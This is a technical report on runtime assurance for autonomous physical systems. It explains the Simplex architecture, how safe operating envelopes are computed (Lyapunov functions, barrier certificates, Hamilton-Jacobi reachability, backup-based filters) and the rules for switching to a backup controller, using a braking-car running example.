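# Runtime assurance for autonomous systems: safety envelopes, controller switching and graded restriction

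## What runtime assurance does and where it came from

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping an automated system safe by checking it while it operates and overriding its unsafe commands. Engineers use it when the system's main controller is too complex to prove safe in advance, as with an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. They leave that controller in charge as long as its commands are safe, and surround it with a few simpler components that they can verify. Applications include aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, walking robots and factory equipment.

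RTA designs differ in what an override does. Many replace the main controller outright, which interrupts the system's task. Others keep it running under tighter limits. Each replacement loses part of the mission, so it matters in practice when tighter limits are enough and when the controller must be replaced.

### The control loop

An automatic control system works in a loop. Sensors measure the *state* of a *physical system* (which engineers call the plant), meaning the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment. For a car driving towards a wall, these are its distance from the wall and its speed. The *controller*, usually software, uses the state to compute a *command*, such as "brake at half strength". The brakes carry out the command, the car responds, and the sensors measure its new state. The loop often repeats many times a second.

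Runtime assurance (RTA) adds a step between the main controller and the physical system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this step as a function that takes the state $x$ and the main controller's desired command, $u_{\text{des}}$, and outputs the command that reaches the system, $u_{\text{act}}$. The function's first priority is to keep the system within its safety rules, and its second is to keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as those rules allow. Most of the time the two commands are identical.

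In the simplest design two components do this work. A *monitor* checks the state and the command of the *primary controller* (the capable but unverified one) and decides whether that command may pass. A *backup controller*, simpler and trusted, supplies a command $u_{\text{b}}$ of its own when it may not. For the car, $u_{\text{b}}$ could be full braking. Written out:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{b}} & \text{if the monitor's switching condition holds} \\ u_{\text{des}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

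The monitor has to switch controllers before a violation becomes unavoidable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no brake will stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the state is still in the *safe set*, the set of states from which an available controller can keep the system within the rules from then on.

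This arrangement works the same way however the primary controller arrives at its commands. The controller can be a conventional program, a neural network or a human. The F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system, for example, treats the pilot as the primary controller.

### Why engineers bound a complex controller instead of verifying it

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years of continuous flight, so test flights can't demonstrate this rate. The evidence has to come largely from analyzing the design, which is difficult for complex software.

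In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) describe verification as testing every possible situation before the system enters service. They consider this impossible for software that adapts, does not always respond in the same way, or has a nearly infinite number of states. They propose instead to prove a bound on the system's behaviour and to move most of the analysis from the complex software to the mechanism that enforces the bound.

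The case for runtime assurance is stronger for controllers that learn. Researchers have proved some properties of neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but the right penalty size is hard to find, and the trained controller still has no guarantee of safety in operation.

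Once a trusted mechanism enforces the bound, verification does not get harder as the primary controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet, relies on this approach. Its operators could not check every submitted program by hand, so they treat each one as a black box and correct any command that would make two robots collide. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the aviation industry's standard for RTA, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues add that aircraft makers benefit commercially because they can use automotive parts, or software whose source code they cannot obtain, without the development records that aviation authorities normally demand.

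RTA still requires proof, though, because it shifts the burden to the components that bound a function. Nagarajan and colleagues report that these components must meet the same level of assurance that the function itself would have needed. RTA also adds cost, parts that can fail and points that an attacker can reach. For these reasons, Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would suffice or where thorough testing of the primary controller is feasible. They also do not regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

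### From safe upgrades to runtime assurance

Simplex, the architecture behind most RTA systems, was originally developed to solve a different problem, which was how to change a plant's software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a factory's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the process down, at a cost of thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want that to happen again.

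The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. But the copies share the same design errors, and voting creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, those still running the old version outvote them. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

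Sha and colleagues' solution was "analytic redundancy", in which two controllers may give different outputs so long as both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. A new, untrusted controller can then run the plant, while a trusted safety unit handles its communication with the outside and can lock it in a safe state. The controller is judged by the state of the plant, which may be operational, a mishap involving damage or injury, or hazardous, meaning neither of these but able to lead to a mishap. To demonstrate the design, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software as it ran, with any bugs they liked. They claim that these changes could improve performance but never worsen it. They do not report the number of trials, so the demonstration is evidence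 that the design worked in front of visitors but does not provide a failure rate.

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues worked out the control problems that such upgrades raise and applied the architecture to a chemical vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors. Later writers often start the history with this paper, although the 1995 report already used the name.

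With Sha's "Using simplicity to control complexity" (2001), the emphasis shifted from the moment of an upgrade to a permanent division of work between two control algorithms. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes one algorithm that is simple enough to verify and another that has more desirable features but is too complicated to verify. The combined system is meant to have the safety of the first and the features of the second.

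The term "run time assurance" (RTA) came from aviation. Nagarajan and colleagues credit a 2013 study by Clark and colleagues, led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with applying the term to the whole framework. Clark and colleagues, however, credit two companies, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, and write that engineers had identified RTA as a key technology as early as 2002. They define RTA broadly, as ensuring the safe operation of a system that contains insufficiently reliable or verified components. It does this using a fallback that detects potential problems and then brings the system to safe operation, "possibly with reduced capabilities and performance".

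### One design, many names

Because several fields arrived at the idea separately, each component has collected a string of names.

| Component | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | advanced, high-performance, complex, nominal or unverified controller; complex function |
| Backup controller | baseline, safety, high-assurance, recovery or reversionary controller; recovery function |
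| Monitor | decision module, safety monitor, watchdog |
| The whole arrangement | safety filtering, active safety, sandboxing; "shield" in machine learning |

The meaning of "baseline" varies between papers. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it for the trusted backup controller, as is common in work on Simplex, but Hobbs and colleagues list a source that uses it for the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish between "recovery" and "reversionary" controllers, which many authors treat as synonyms. A recovery controller gets the system out of an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the job, with lower performance.

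In the classic Simplex design, the fallback is another automatic controller, not a person as new readers often assume. Phan and colleagues describe a backup controller that engineers have certified beforehand, and a monitor that switches to it when the system could leave its safety region within the next update period, which is too soon to call in a person. People do back up many other automated systems. Test flights of autonomous aircraft usually have a safety pilot, and when Clark and colleagues wrote in 2013, California law required a human driver in Google's experimental cars. But they wrote that a certified bounding algorithm would have to replace that driver before such cars could become a reality.

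### What an override can do

Switching to a backup is one response among several. From the mildest to the most severe, an RTA system can:

1. Pass the primary controller's command unchanged.
2. Correct the command, changing it as little as safety requires. The primary controller goes on steering, and a component that works this way is a *safety filter*.
3. Restrict the operating mode. The primary controller keeps its job but gets a lower top speed, a smaller area or a shorter list of permitted actions. Nagarajan and colleagues name cruise speed, altitude, area and duration of flight among the limits that RTA can enforce on a drone.
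4. Switch to a backup controller, which ignores the primary controller's commands until the monitor gives control back, if it ever does.
5. Stop. A car or a hovering aircraft can come to rest in a safe place. An aeroplane with fixed wings cannot, and its nearest equivalent is to fly in safe circles.
6. Hand over to a person.

The responses are ordered by how much of the automation is still working, not by danger. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be riskier than switching to a backup controller that drives on to the next exit. The responses also overlap, because backup controllers often bring the system to a stop.

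### Graded restriction and the intermediate mode

This report uses *graded restriction* as a working term for limiting what a system may do, in steps or continuously, as risk rises, and lifting the limits as the risk falls. Engineers more often write "graceful degradation" or "degraded mode", but those terms are too broad here because they describe what the whole system can still do without specifying which controller is doing it.

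In the test case used by Phan and colleagues, when a ground rover's battery runs low, a backup called the recharge controller sends it to the power station it visited most recently. "Degraded mode" would be a fair description, since the rover is still moving and still useful, but the primary mission planner has lost control completely. The reduced capabilities in the 2013 definition can also be of this sort, with the system doing less while a backup has full control.

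An *intermediate mode*, between full authority and complete replacement, has to pass three tests:

- The primary controller still does useful work.
- Its authority has a defined limit, such as a speed, a boundary on a map or a list of actions, that a monitor can check.
- A rule governs moves in both directions, so that it is settled in advance when the limit applies and when it ends.

Suppose a delivery robot's camera gets dirty. The robot has an intermediate mode if it slows to walking pace while still planning its own route, then returns to normal speed once the image has been clear for ten seconds. If the speed limit stays on until somebody removes it, the robot does not have such a mode because it has no rule for returning to normal speed, and a temporary fault can keep it slow for the rest of the day.

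Having several thresholds is not enough. US stock exchanges have three levels of "circuit breaker", which Hobbs and colleagues cite as an everyday analogue of RTA, but each level halts trading. The plain Simplex switch fails the first test because the primary controller's commands have no effect while the backup is in control. A safety filter passes all three tests without a separate mode, because the range of commands it permits narrows as the system approaches the edge of the safe set and widens as it moves away.

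The idea of relaxing restrictions gradually is nearly as old as Simplex. Sha and colleagues proposed surrounding a new software component with extra safety checks and detailed monitoring, then removing some of them over the component's life in service as its risk decreased. An intermediate mode applies the same reasoning to the controller's authority, and may have to adjust it within seconds.

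## How a safe operating envelope is computed

Engineers have to compute the boundary of the safe set before a monitor can intervene in time. This boundary determines how much freedom the primary controller has. Some methods of computing it also produce milder limits inside the boundary, which graded restriction needs.

### Breaking no rule and being safe

Engineers start by writing each safety rule as a function $\varphi_i(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive as long as the system obeys the rule. The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies all $M$ rules at this moment:

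$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M\}$$

Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. Here $\varphi$ is the distance between them in metres, minus 30. A wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing fast is in the constraint set, even if it can no longer turn away in time. The car two feet from a wall is also in its constraint set, although at 100 miles an hour it would need about 200 metres to stop with fairly hard braking of 5 m/s².

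The constraint set follows directly from the rules. To find the safe set, engineers also need to know how the system moves and how much its controls can change that motion.

### Invariance and the viability kernel

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it:

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \ \text{ for all } t \ge t_0$$

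A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller, so the same state can be safe with one backup controller and unsafe with another.

A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the actuator limits. The largest control invariant set inside the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. No controller can prevent a violation once the system is outside this kernel. Any correctly computed safe set lies within the kernel, but most methods miss some of it.

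Under mild conditions, Nagumo's theorem lets engineers test a candidate set $\{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$ by checking only its boundary, rather than following every possible path through the set. Wherever $h(x) = 0$, the motion of the system must not make $h$ decrease.

### A braking car and its two envelopes

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it is safe if

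$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

In the form above, $h = 2ad - v^2$. If the car brakes at a rate $b$, then $h$ changes at a rate of $2v(b-a)$. On the boundary, full braking ($b = a$) holds $h$ at zero and the car stops just as it reaches the wall, so the set satisfies Nagumo's condition. No controller can stop the car in a shorter distance than full braking, so this set is also the viability kernel.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and 100 metres if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². Each braking rate has its own envelope. The envelope for gentle braking lies entirely inside the one for hard braking, because a car that can stop in time by braking gently can also stop in time by braking hard.

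An intermediate response can work in the band between the two envelopes. At 20 m/s, the band runs from 100 metres to 40 metres from the wall, and a car that does not slow down crosses it in three seconds. A monitor with only the larger envelope does nothing until the car is 40 metres from the wall, then has to brake fully. Within the band, a monitor with both envelopes can cap the speed that the primary controller may request and keep full braking in reserve. At 60 metres, for example, the gentle envelope allows 15.5 m/s and the hard one 24.5 m/s. The envelopes supply the limits but not the rules for applying and lifting them.

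### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Few systems are simple enough for engineers to find the envelope by hand. One general tool is a *Lyapunov function*, $V(x)$, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and away from that point it always falls while a given controller is running. Since $V$ cannot rise, a system that starts in the set of states with $V \le c$ stays in it, so the set is forward invariant. If it also lies inside the constraint set, it is a safe set. The invariant set is also part of the controller's *region of attraction*, the states from which the controller brings the system back to the resting point.

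The method takes as its input a model of the system running under the backup controller. If the model is linear, $\dot{x} = Ax$, engineers can use $V = x^\top P x$ and find the matrix $P$ by solving

$$A^\top P + PA = -Q$$

for any positive definite matrix $Q$ they choose. The output is an ellipsoid around the resting point. The calculation is cheap, even for systems with dozens of state variables.

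An ellipsoid, however, rarely fits the true boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped mass on a spring, whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The function $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$ falls along every path, and the ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the square of permitted states, covering about 69% of it. Some of the remaining states are unsafe, such as those where the mass is at a position limit and still moving outwards, but from others the mass would stay within its limits.

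*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason an envelope can be smaller than necessary. If a single Lyapunov function has to work in all operating conditions, the worst condition determines the size of the envelope in all the others.

### Barrier certificates and sum-of-squares optimisation

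A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles down, which is more than safety requires. A *barrier certificate* shows only that the system never gets from its permitted starting states to the unsafe ones. It is a function $B(x)$ that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. A system that starts at or below zero can then never reach the unsafe states. (The signs are the reverse of those for $h$.)

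The difficulty is that these conditions must hold at infinitely many states. *Sum-of-squares* (SOS) optimisation makes them checkable when the model and the sets consist of polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, as with

$$x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2 = (x-y)^2 + y^2$$

Engineers require the polynomial in each condition to take this form, and a computer then searches for suitable coefficients. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. If it succeeds, the result proves that the conditions hold. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) gives an example in which the search finds a degree-4 certificate that rules out a collision. The search is easier if the inequality has to hold only in the region of interest. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with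 Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) describes the usual way to do this, which is to add a polynomial that relaxes the condition everywhere else.

The region inside a polynomial boundary can be much larger than an ellipsoid. In an example from *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018), the region certified by a barrier certificate had 297.4% more volume than the one obtained from a Lyapunov function, or almost four times as much. The gain depends on the Lyapunov function used for comparison. In at least one of the paper's two examples, that function was a random choice, and a better one would have narrowed the gap.

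### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backwards from failure, assuming that disturbances such as wind will be as harmful as possible. It computes the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. From any state outside the tube, the controller can keep the system safe for that long.

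The inputs are a model of the system, the limits on its commands and disturbances, and a function $\ell(x)$ that measures the distance to failure and is zero or negative once failure has occurred. The method computes a *value function* $V$ (not the Lyapunov function above). This is the smallest value that $\ell$ reaches when the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. In steps of time $k$, as Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it:

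$$V(x,k) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d),\,k+1\big)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the command, $d$ the disturbance and $f$ the model that gives the next state. The calculation starts at the last time step, where $V = \ell$, and works backward one step at a time. At each state it finds the command whose worst-case outcome is least harmful, then records the smaller of that outcome's value and the current distance to failure. In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

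For the braking car with no disturbance, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall and the computation gives $V = d - v^2/2a$. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, with hard braking, $V$ is 20 metres, the gap left after an emergency stop. Because $V$ is a margin rather than a yes-or-no result, one computation yields nested boundaries, such as the states with at least 20 metres to spare and those with at least 10. A designer could attach a milder or stricter limit to each. The computation also produces the best command at every state. If the time horizon is long enough, the computed safe set is the viability kernel, apart from numerical error.

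This method scales poorly because the standard solvers store $V$ on a grid covering the whole state space, and each new state variable multiplies the number of grid points. The table compares this growth with the number of unknowns in the other two methods.

| State variables | Quadratic Lyapunov function: entries in $P$ | Degree-4 SOS condition: matrix entries | Grid with 51 points per variable |
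|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 2,601 |
| 4 | 10 | 120 | 6.8 million |
| 6 | 21 | 406 | 17.6 billion |
| 13 | 91 | 5,565 | about 10²² |

The SOS column understates the computation required, because the work of solving a semidefinite program grows much faster than the number of unknowns. A certificate of higher degree can follow the true boundary more closely, but it needs a far larger matrix. Grid methods still become impractical at a smaller number of state variables than SOS. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the limit for grids at fewer than six state variables in typical cases, while a drone that moves and rotates in three dimensions has about 12.

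Below that limit, the calculation has become much faster. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing a tube before a mission, then look up the stored result during it. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute the tube while the system runs. Unlike a stored envelope, a fresh one can account for changes in the wind or the road's grip. On a workstation graphics processor, their program solves a standard pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second. With four variables, it takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, but 220 milliseconds on a grid of 51, which is too slow for a loop that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. They have also not yet tested their solver as a safety layer on a robot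 whose conditions change during a mission.

### Checking one state at a time

All these methods produce an *explicit* safe set, a formula or table that engineers prepare in advance and the monitor consults. An *implicit* safe set has no such formula or table, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks whether it ends safely.

The simulation cannot run forever, so it needs a safe place to end. Engineers choose a *backup set* $C_b$, a set of states, usually small, in which they already know that the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If $\phi^{u_b}(t;x)$ is the state that the backup controller reaches after $t$ seconds from $x$, the implicit safe set for a look-ahead of $T$ seconds is

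$$C_S = \{x : \phi^{u_b}(t;x) \in C_A \ \text{for all } t \in [0,T], \ \text{and } \phi^{u_b}(T;x) \in C_b\}$$

For the car, a natural backup set is "stationary, short of the wall". If the car is 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, simulated hard braking stops it after four seconds with 20 metres left, so the state is safe. If it is 30 metres away at the same speed, the simulated car hits the wall after two seconds, still moving at 10 m/s, so the state is unsafe. In the first case, four seconds of simulation are enough to show that the car will never hit the wall, because it stays stationary once it has stopped.

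The backup set depends on the system. A fixed-wing aircraft can use safe circles, and a spacecraft inspecting another can use orbits around it that keep a safe distance without thrust. Engineers prefer a region with some volume to a single resting point, because the slightest push takes the system off a single point. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes one such region, a Lyapunov ellipsoid around a point where the system can come to rest.

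Simulating one manoeuvre is feasible for systems far too complex for a grid. Changes are also easier to handle, because engineers update the simulation model instead of recomputing a whole set. However, the monitor has to run the simulation at every state during operation, as Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) note in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*. The computer also tests the simulated path only at separate moments, so it can miss a violation between them. A drone at 20 m/s covers two metres between tests a tenth of a second apart, which is enough to pass through a wall undetected. *SafeSpace* (2026) therefore treats the set of states that pass such tests as a relaxation of the true safe set. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest spacing the tests more closely or adding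 a safety margin where it is not.

### A larger backup set or a longer look-ahead

With a look-ahead of zero, the implicit safe set is the backup set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such designs, shows how the implicit safe set grows as the look-ahead gets longer. Engineers can therefore enlarge the envelope by finding a bigger backup set in advance or by simulating further ahead during operation.

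In the car example, suppose the backup set contains only stationary cars and the monitor looks two seconds ahead. Hard braking slows the car by 10 m/s in that time. A car at 20 m/s then counts as unsafe even a kilometre from the wall, because the simulation ends before the car has stopped. Either a four-second look-ahead or a larger backup set solves this problem. If engineers use the gentle-braking envelope as the backup set, the car a kilometre away is already inside it and needs no simulation. From 60 metres, hard braking brings the car into that envelope after 1.7 seconds, so a two-second look-ahead is enough. The monitor needs the full four seconds only at the very edge of the safe region, 40 metres from the wall.

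Both options have drawbacks. Large backup sets are as hard to compute as any other explicit safe set. Long simulations take computing time and become less accurate the further they run, because small errors in the measured state or the model build up.

A further limit of implicit sets is that they contain only the states that one particular backup manoeuvre can rescue. If a car's backup controller only brakes, for example, the implicit set leaves out every state in which the car can avoid an obstacle only by swerving. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) identifies this dependence on the backup controller as the main restriction on the size of the set and offers a more general construction. Other work from 2026 addresses the same restriction. SafeSpace combines the safe sets of several backup controllers. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares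 Reachability* (2026) uses SOS optimisation to find a larger backup set together with its controller. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) proposes storing pieces of earlier backup trajectories, so that a new simulation can end on one of them instead of continuing to the original backup set.

### What a small envelope costs

An envelope that is too large can cause an accident, so engineers accept *conservative* envelopes, which are smaller than necessary and whose only drawback is lost performance. The loss can be considerable. If engineers could certify only the gentle-braking envelope for the car, a simple monitor would take control at 100 metres, although the car could safely have continued for another 60.

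Jäger and colleagues measured this effect on a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path. They describe the robot with two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. Their method first finds a small ellipsoid in which the backup controller is certain to settle. It then divides the other states into cells and proves for each one that the backup controller brings the robot into the ellipsoid without letting it stray more than a metre from the path. A laptop took about 100 minutes to do this for one setting of the controller, which is a long time for a system with two variables.

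The proof is repeated for separate ranges of path curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor applies only the results for the bends just ahead, so the envelope is at least as large as one that must hold for every bend. The limits on the primary controller therefore loosen and tighten with the path, but reaching the boundary still triggers a complete switch to a backup. The monitor takes 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide.

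In simulation, Jäger and colleagues injected a steering fault and recorded how far the robot had strayed when the monitor took over. The average was 0.406 metres with one backup controller available and 0.392 metres with the other. With both available, the robot could stray 0.439 metres on average before the monitor took over, which is 8% and 12% further, and it still stayed within the one-metre limit in all 1,000 runs. On the physical robot, predicting a single control step ahead, which had been enough in that simulation, let the robot stray several metres. Only a prediction of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within the limit in every test on circular tracks. Predicting further ahead leaves a margin for errors in the model, but it also makes the monitor intervene earlier, which gives up some of the space gained by better computation.

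### Learned envelopes

To handle more state variables, researchers have replaced the grid with a neural network. The best-known method is DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. It trains a network to approximate the value function by penalising outputs that violate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so training doesn't require precomputed solutions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach still needs a lot of data to locate the boundary accurately in complex systems.

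One cause of instability is the need for accurate slopes of the value function, which Feng and colleagues avoid by comparing its values at neighbouring states. In a test problem with 80 state variables and a known solution, their network passed about 2% of the states it should have rejected. They also trained networks for a simulated drone with 13 state variables that has to fly through a gate. Their method produced a verified safe set covering 3.65% of the state space, while two other methods produced none. The set is small mainly because in most random starting states the drone is already falling too fast to recover. Their controller succeeded from only 4.8% of random starting states. One of the other methods labelled 68% of the states safe, although its controller did not succeed from any.

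"Verified" has a weaker meaning here than in the SOS method. It means, with very high statistical confidence, that at most 1% of the states in the set lead to a violation. That is good evidence for a laboratory robot, but it falls far short of commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Feng and colleagues also tried a learned filter on a small physical racing car. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision on a track that was new to it, whereas the unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap.

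A learned envelope can also be nearly correct and still fail in use. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports a test of DeepReach on a simulated drone among obstacles. Some controller could have avoided a collision from all but 0.7% of the states that the network classed as safe, but the network's own controller crashed from 13% of them. The test was hard because the network had to cover an area 8.6 times larger than in other trials with the same amount of training. Still, a monitor that relied on this envelope would have handed control to a backup that often could not avoid a collision.

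Newer methods try to err on the safe side. *ConDR* (2026) describes a network trained to overestimate the unsafe set. Earlier corrections measured the network's worst error and expanded the unsafe set by that amount everywhere, which shrinks the safe envelope even where the network is accurate. Like *ConDR*, the drone paper builds the caution into training, by training its value function to stay below the true one. In areas without obstacles, the function did not wrongly classify any of a million sampled states as safe, but among densely packed obstacles the underestimation removed much of the envelope.

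## How control passes to the backup controller and back

The safe set shows where recovery is possible, but the monitor still needs one rule for taking control from the primary controller and another for giving it back. In the Simplex architecture, control switches completely in both directions, so only one controller has control at any moment.

### One control cycle

A Simplex monitor goes through the same steps in every control cycle:

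1. It reads the current state $x$ and the primary controller's proposed command $u_{\text{des}}$.
2. It uses a model $F$ of the system to predict $F(x, u_{\text{des}})$, the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
3. It tests whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from the predicted state.
4. If so, it passes the command. If not, it sends the backup controller's command $u_{\text{b}}$ instead.

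With $C_S$ as the safe set of the backup controller, the switching rule is

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the third step that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor either checks whether the predicted state is in an explicit safe set or simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state.

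The rule keeps a system safe if it starts in the safe set. A command passes only if the next state is in the set. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller acts, and by definition the system cannot leave the set under that controller. The next state is in the set either way, so the same reasoning applies to the next cycle.

Some monitors ignore the proposed command and look only at the current state. They use the margin $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and switch when it gets too small:

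$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{b}} & \text{if } h(x) \le \varepsilon \\ u_{\text{des}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\varepsilon$ sets the width of a buffer inside the boundary. The buffer has to be wide enough to cover anything the primary controller might do before the next check. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality reversed, but in their explanation the backup controller acts near the boundary, as it does here.)

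### How delay moves the switching point

The car from the earlier examples, driving at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks it every half second. If the car is 41 metres from the wall at one check and holds its speed, it is only 31 metres away at the next, too close to stop in time. So the monitor can let the car hold its speed only if it is at least 50 metres from the wall at each check.

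If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, it covers 10.25 metres in the half second and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 44.1 metres, so the threshold rises to about 54 metres. For any commanded acceleration $p$ and time between checks $\Delta$, the car needs a distance of at least

$$d \ge v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}p\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + p\Delta)^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s, this gives a different threshold for each command:

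| Command for the next half second | Shortest distance at which it is safe |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 54 m |
| Hold speed | 50 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 46 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m |

A monitor that predicts the effect of each command can apply all of these thresholds. One that checks only the current state must assume the worst command and switch at 54 metres, even if the primary controller has already begun to brake.

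A fixed buffer also wastes space at low speeds. For a car that does not accelerate, $\varepsilon = 100$ in $h = 2ad - v^2$ adds the ten metres needed at 20 m/s. At 10 m/s, it still adds ten, although the car covers only five metres between checks. Delays in computing the result or applying the brakes raise the thresholds just as a longer interval between checks does.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the classic design, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller can recover from every state in the safe set. This rules out many of the most capable controllers as backups, including neural networks and *model-predictive control*, which repeatedly optimises a short plan of future commands. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so the backup controller can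 be unverified and even wrong some of the time.

In each cycle, the backup controller builds a plan that starts with the primary controller's command and continues with commands of its own, which are meant to bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the plan breaks no rule at any step and the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever.

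- If the plan passes, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command, which is the primary controller's.
- If the plan fails, or does not arrive or finish its check in time, the monitor keeps the old plan and carries out the next command in it.

Suppose the primary controller in the car always commands a speed of 20 m/s. At 56 metres from the wall, the backup proposes to hold speed for half a second and then brake fully. The car would stop 6 metres short of the wall, so the monitor stores the plan and the car drives on. At 46 metres, the car would hit the wall if it followed the same proposal. The monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, which now consists only of braking and still stops the car 6 metres short.

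The safety proof shows that the system always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one. But a monitor that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions, and the primary controller would then never act.

Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives three conditions under which the primary controller keeps control throughout. Each of its commands must leave a way to stay safe, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe plan. An imperfect backup controller does not meet the second condition, so in practice the primary controller can lose control after a harmless command because the backup failed to find a plan.

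#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units and have to cross to the opposite side. The primary controller steers them to their targets, while the backup only tries to get them out of the circle. Both use model-predictive control that discourages robots from getting close to each other but does not guarantee a minimum distance.

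With seven robots, the backup controller at one point proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and all seven robots reached safety by following the stored plan. With twelve robots, the monitor fell back on a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the allowed minimum of 1.7.

In this study, the monitor's test for permanent safety can accept an unsafe plan. It accepts a plan if the robots stay far enough apart during it and end on straight courses that do not cross. But after the plan ends, a fast robot could overtake a slow one on a parallel course less than 1.7 units away. This is unlikely to have affected the results, because the backup controller sends the robots outwards in different directions. Still, the safety theorem holds only if the test is correct.

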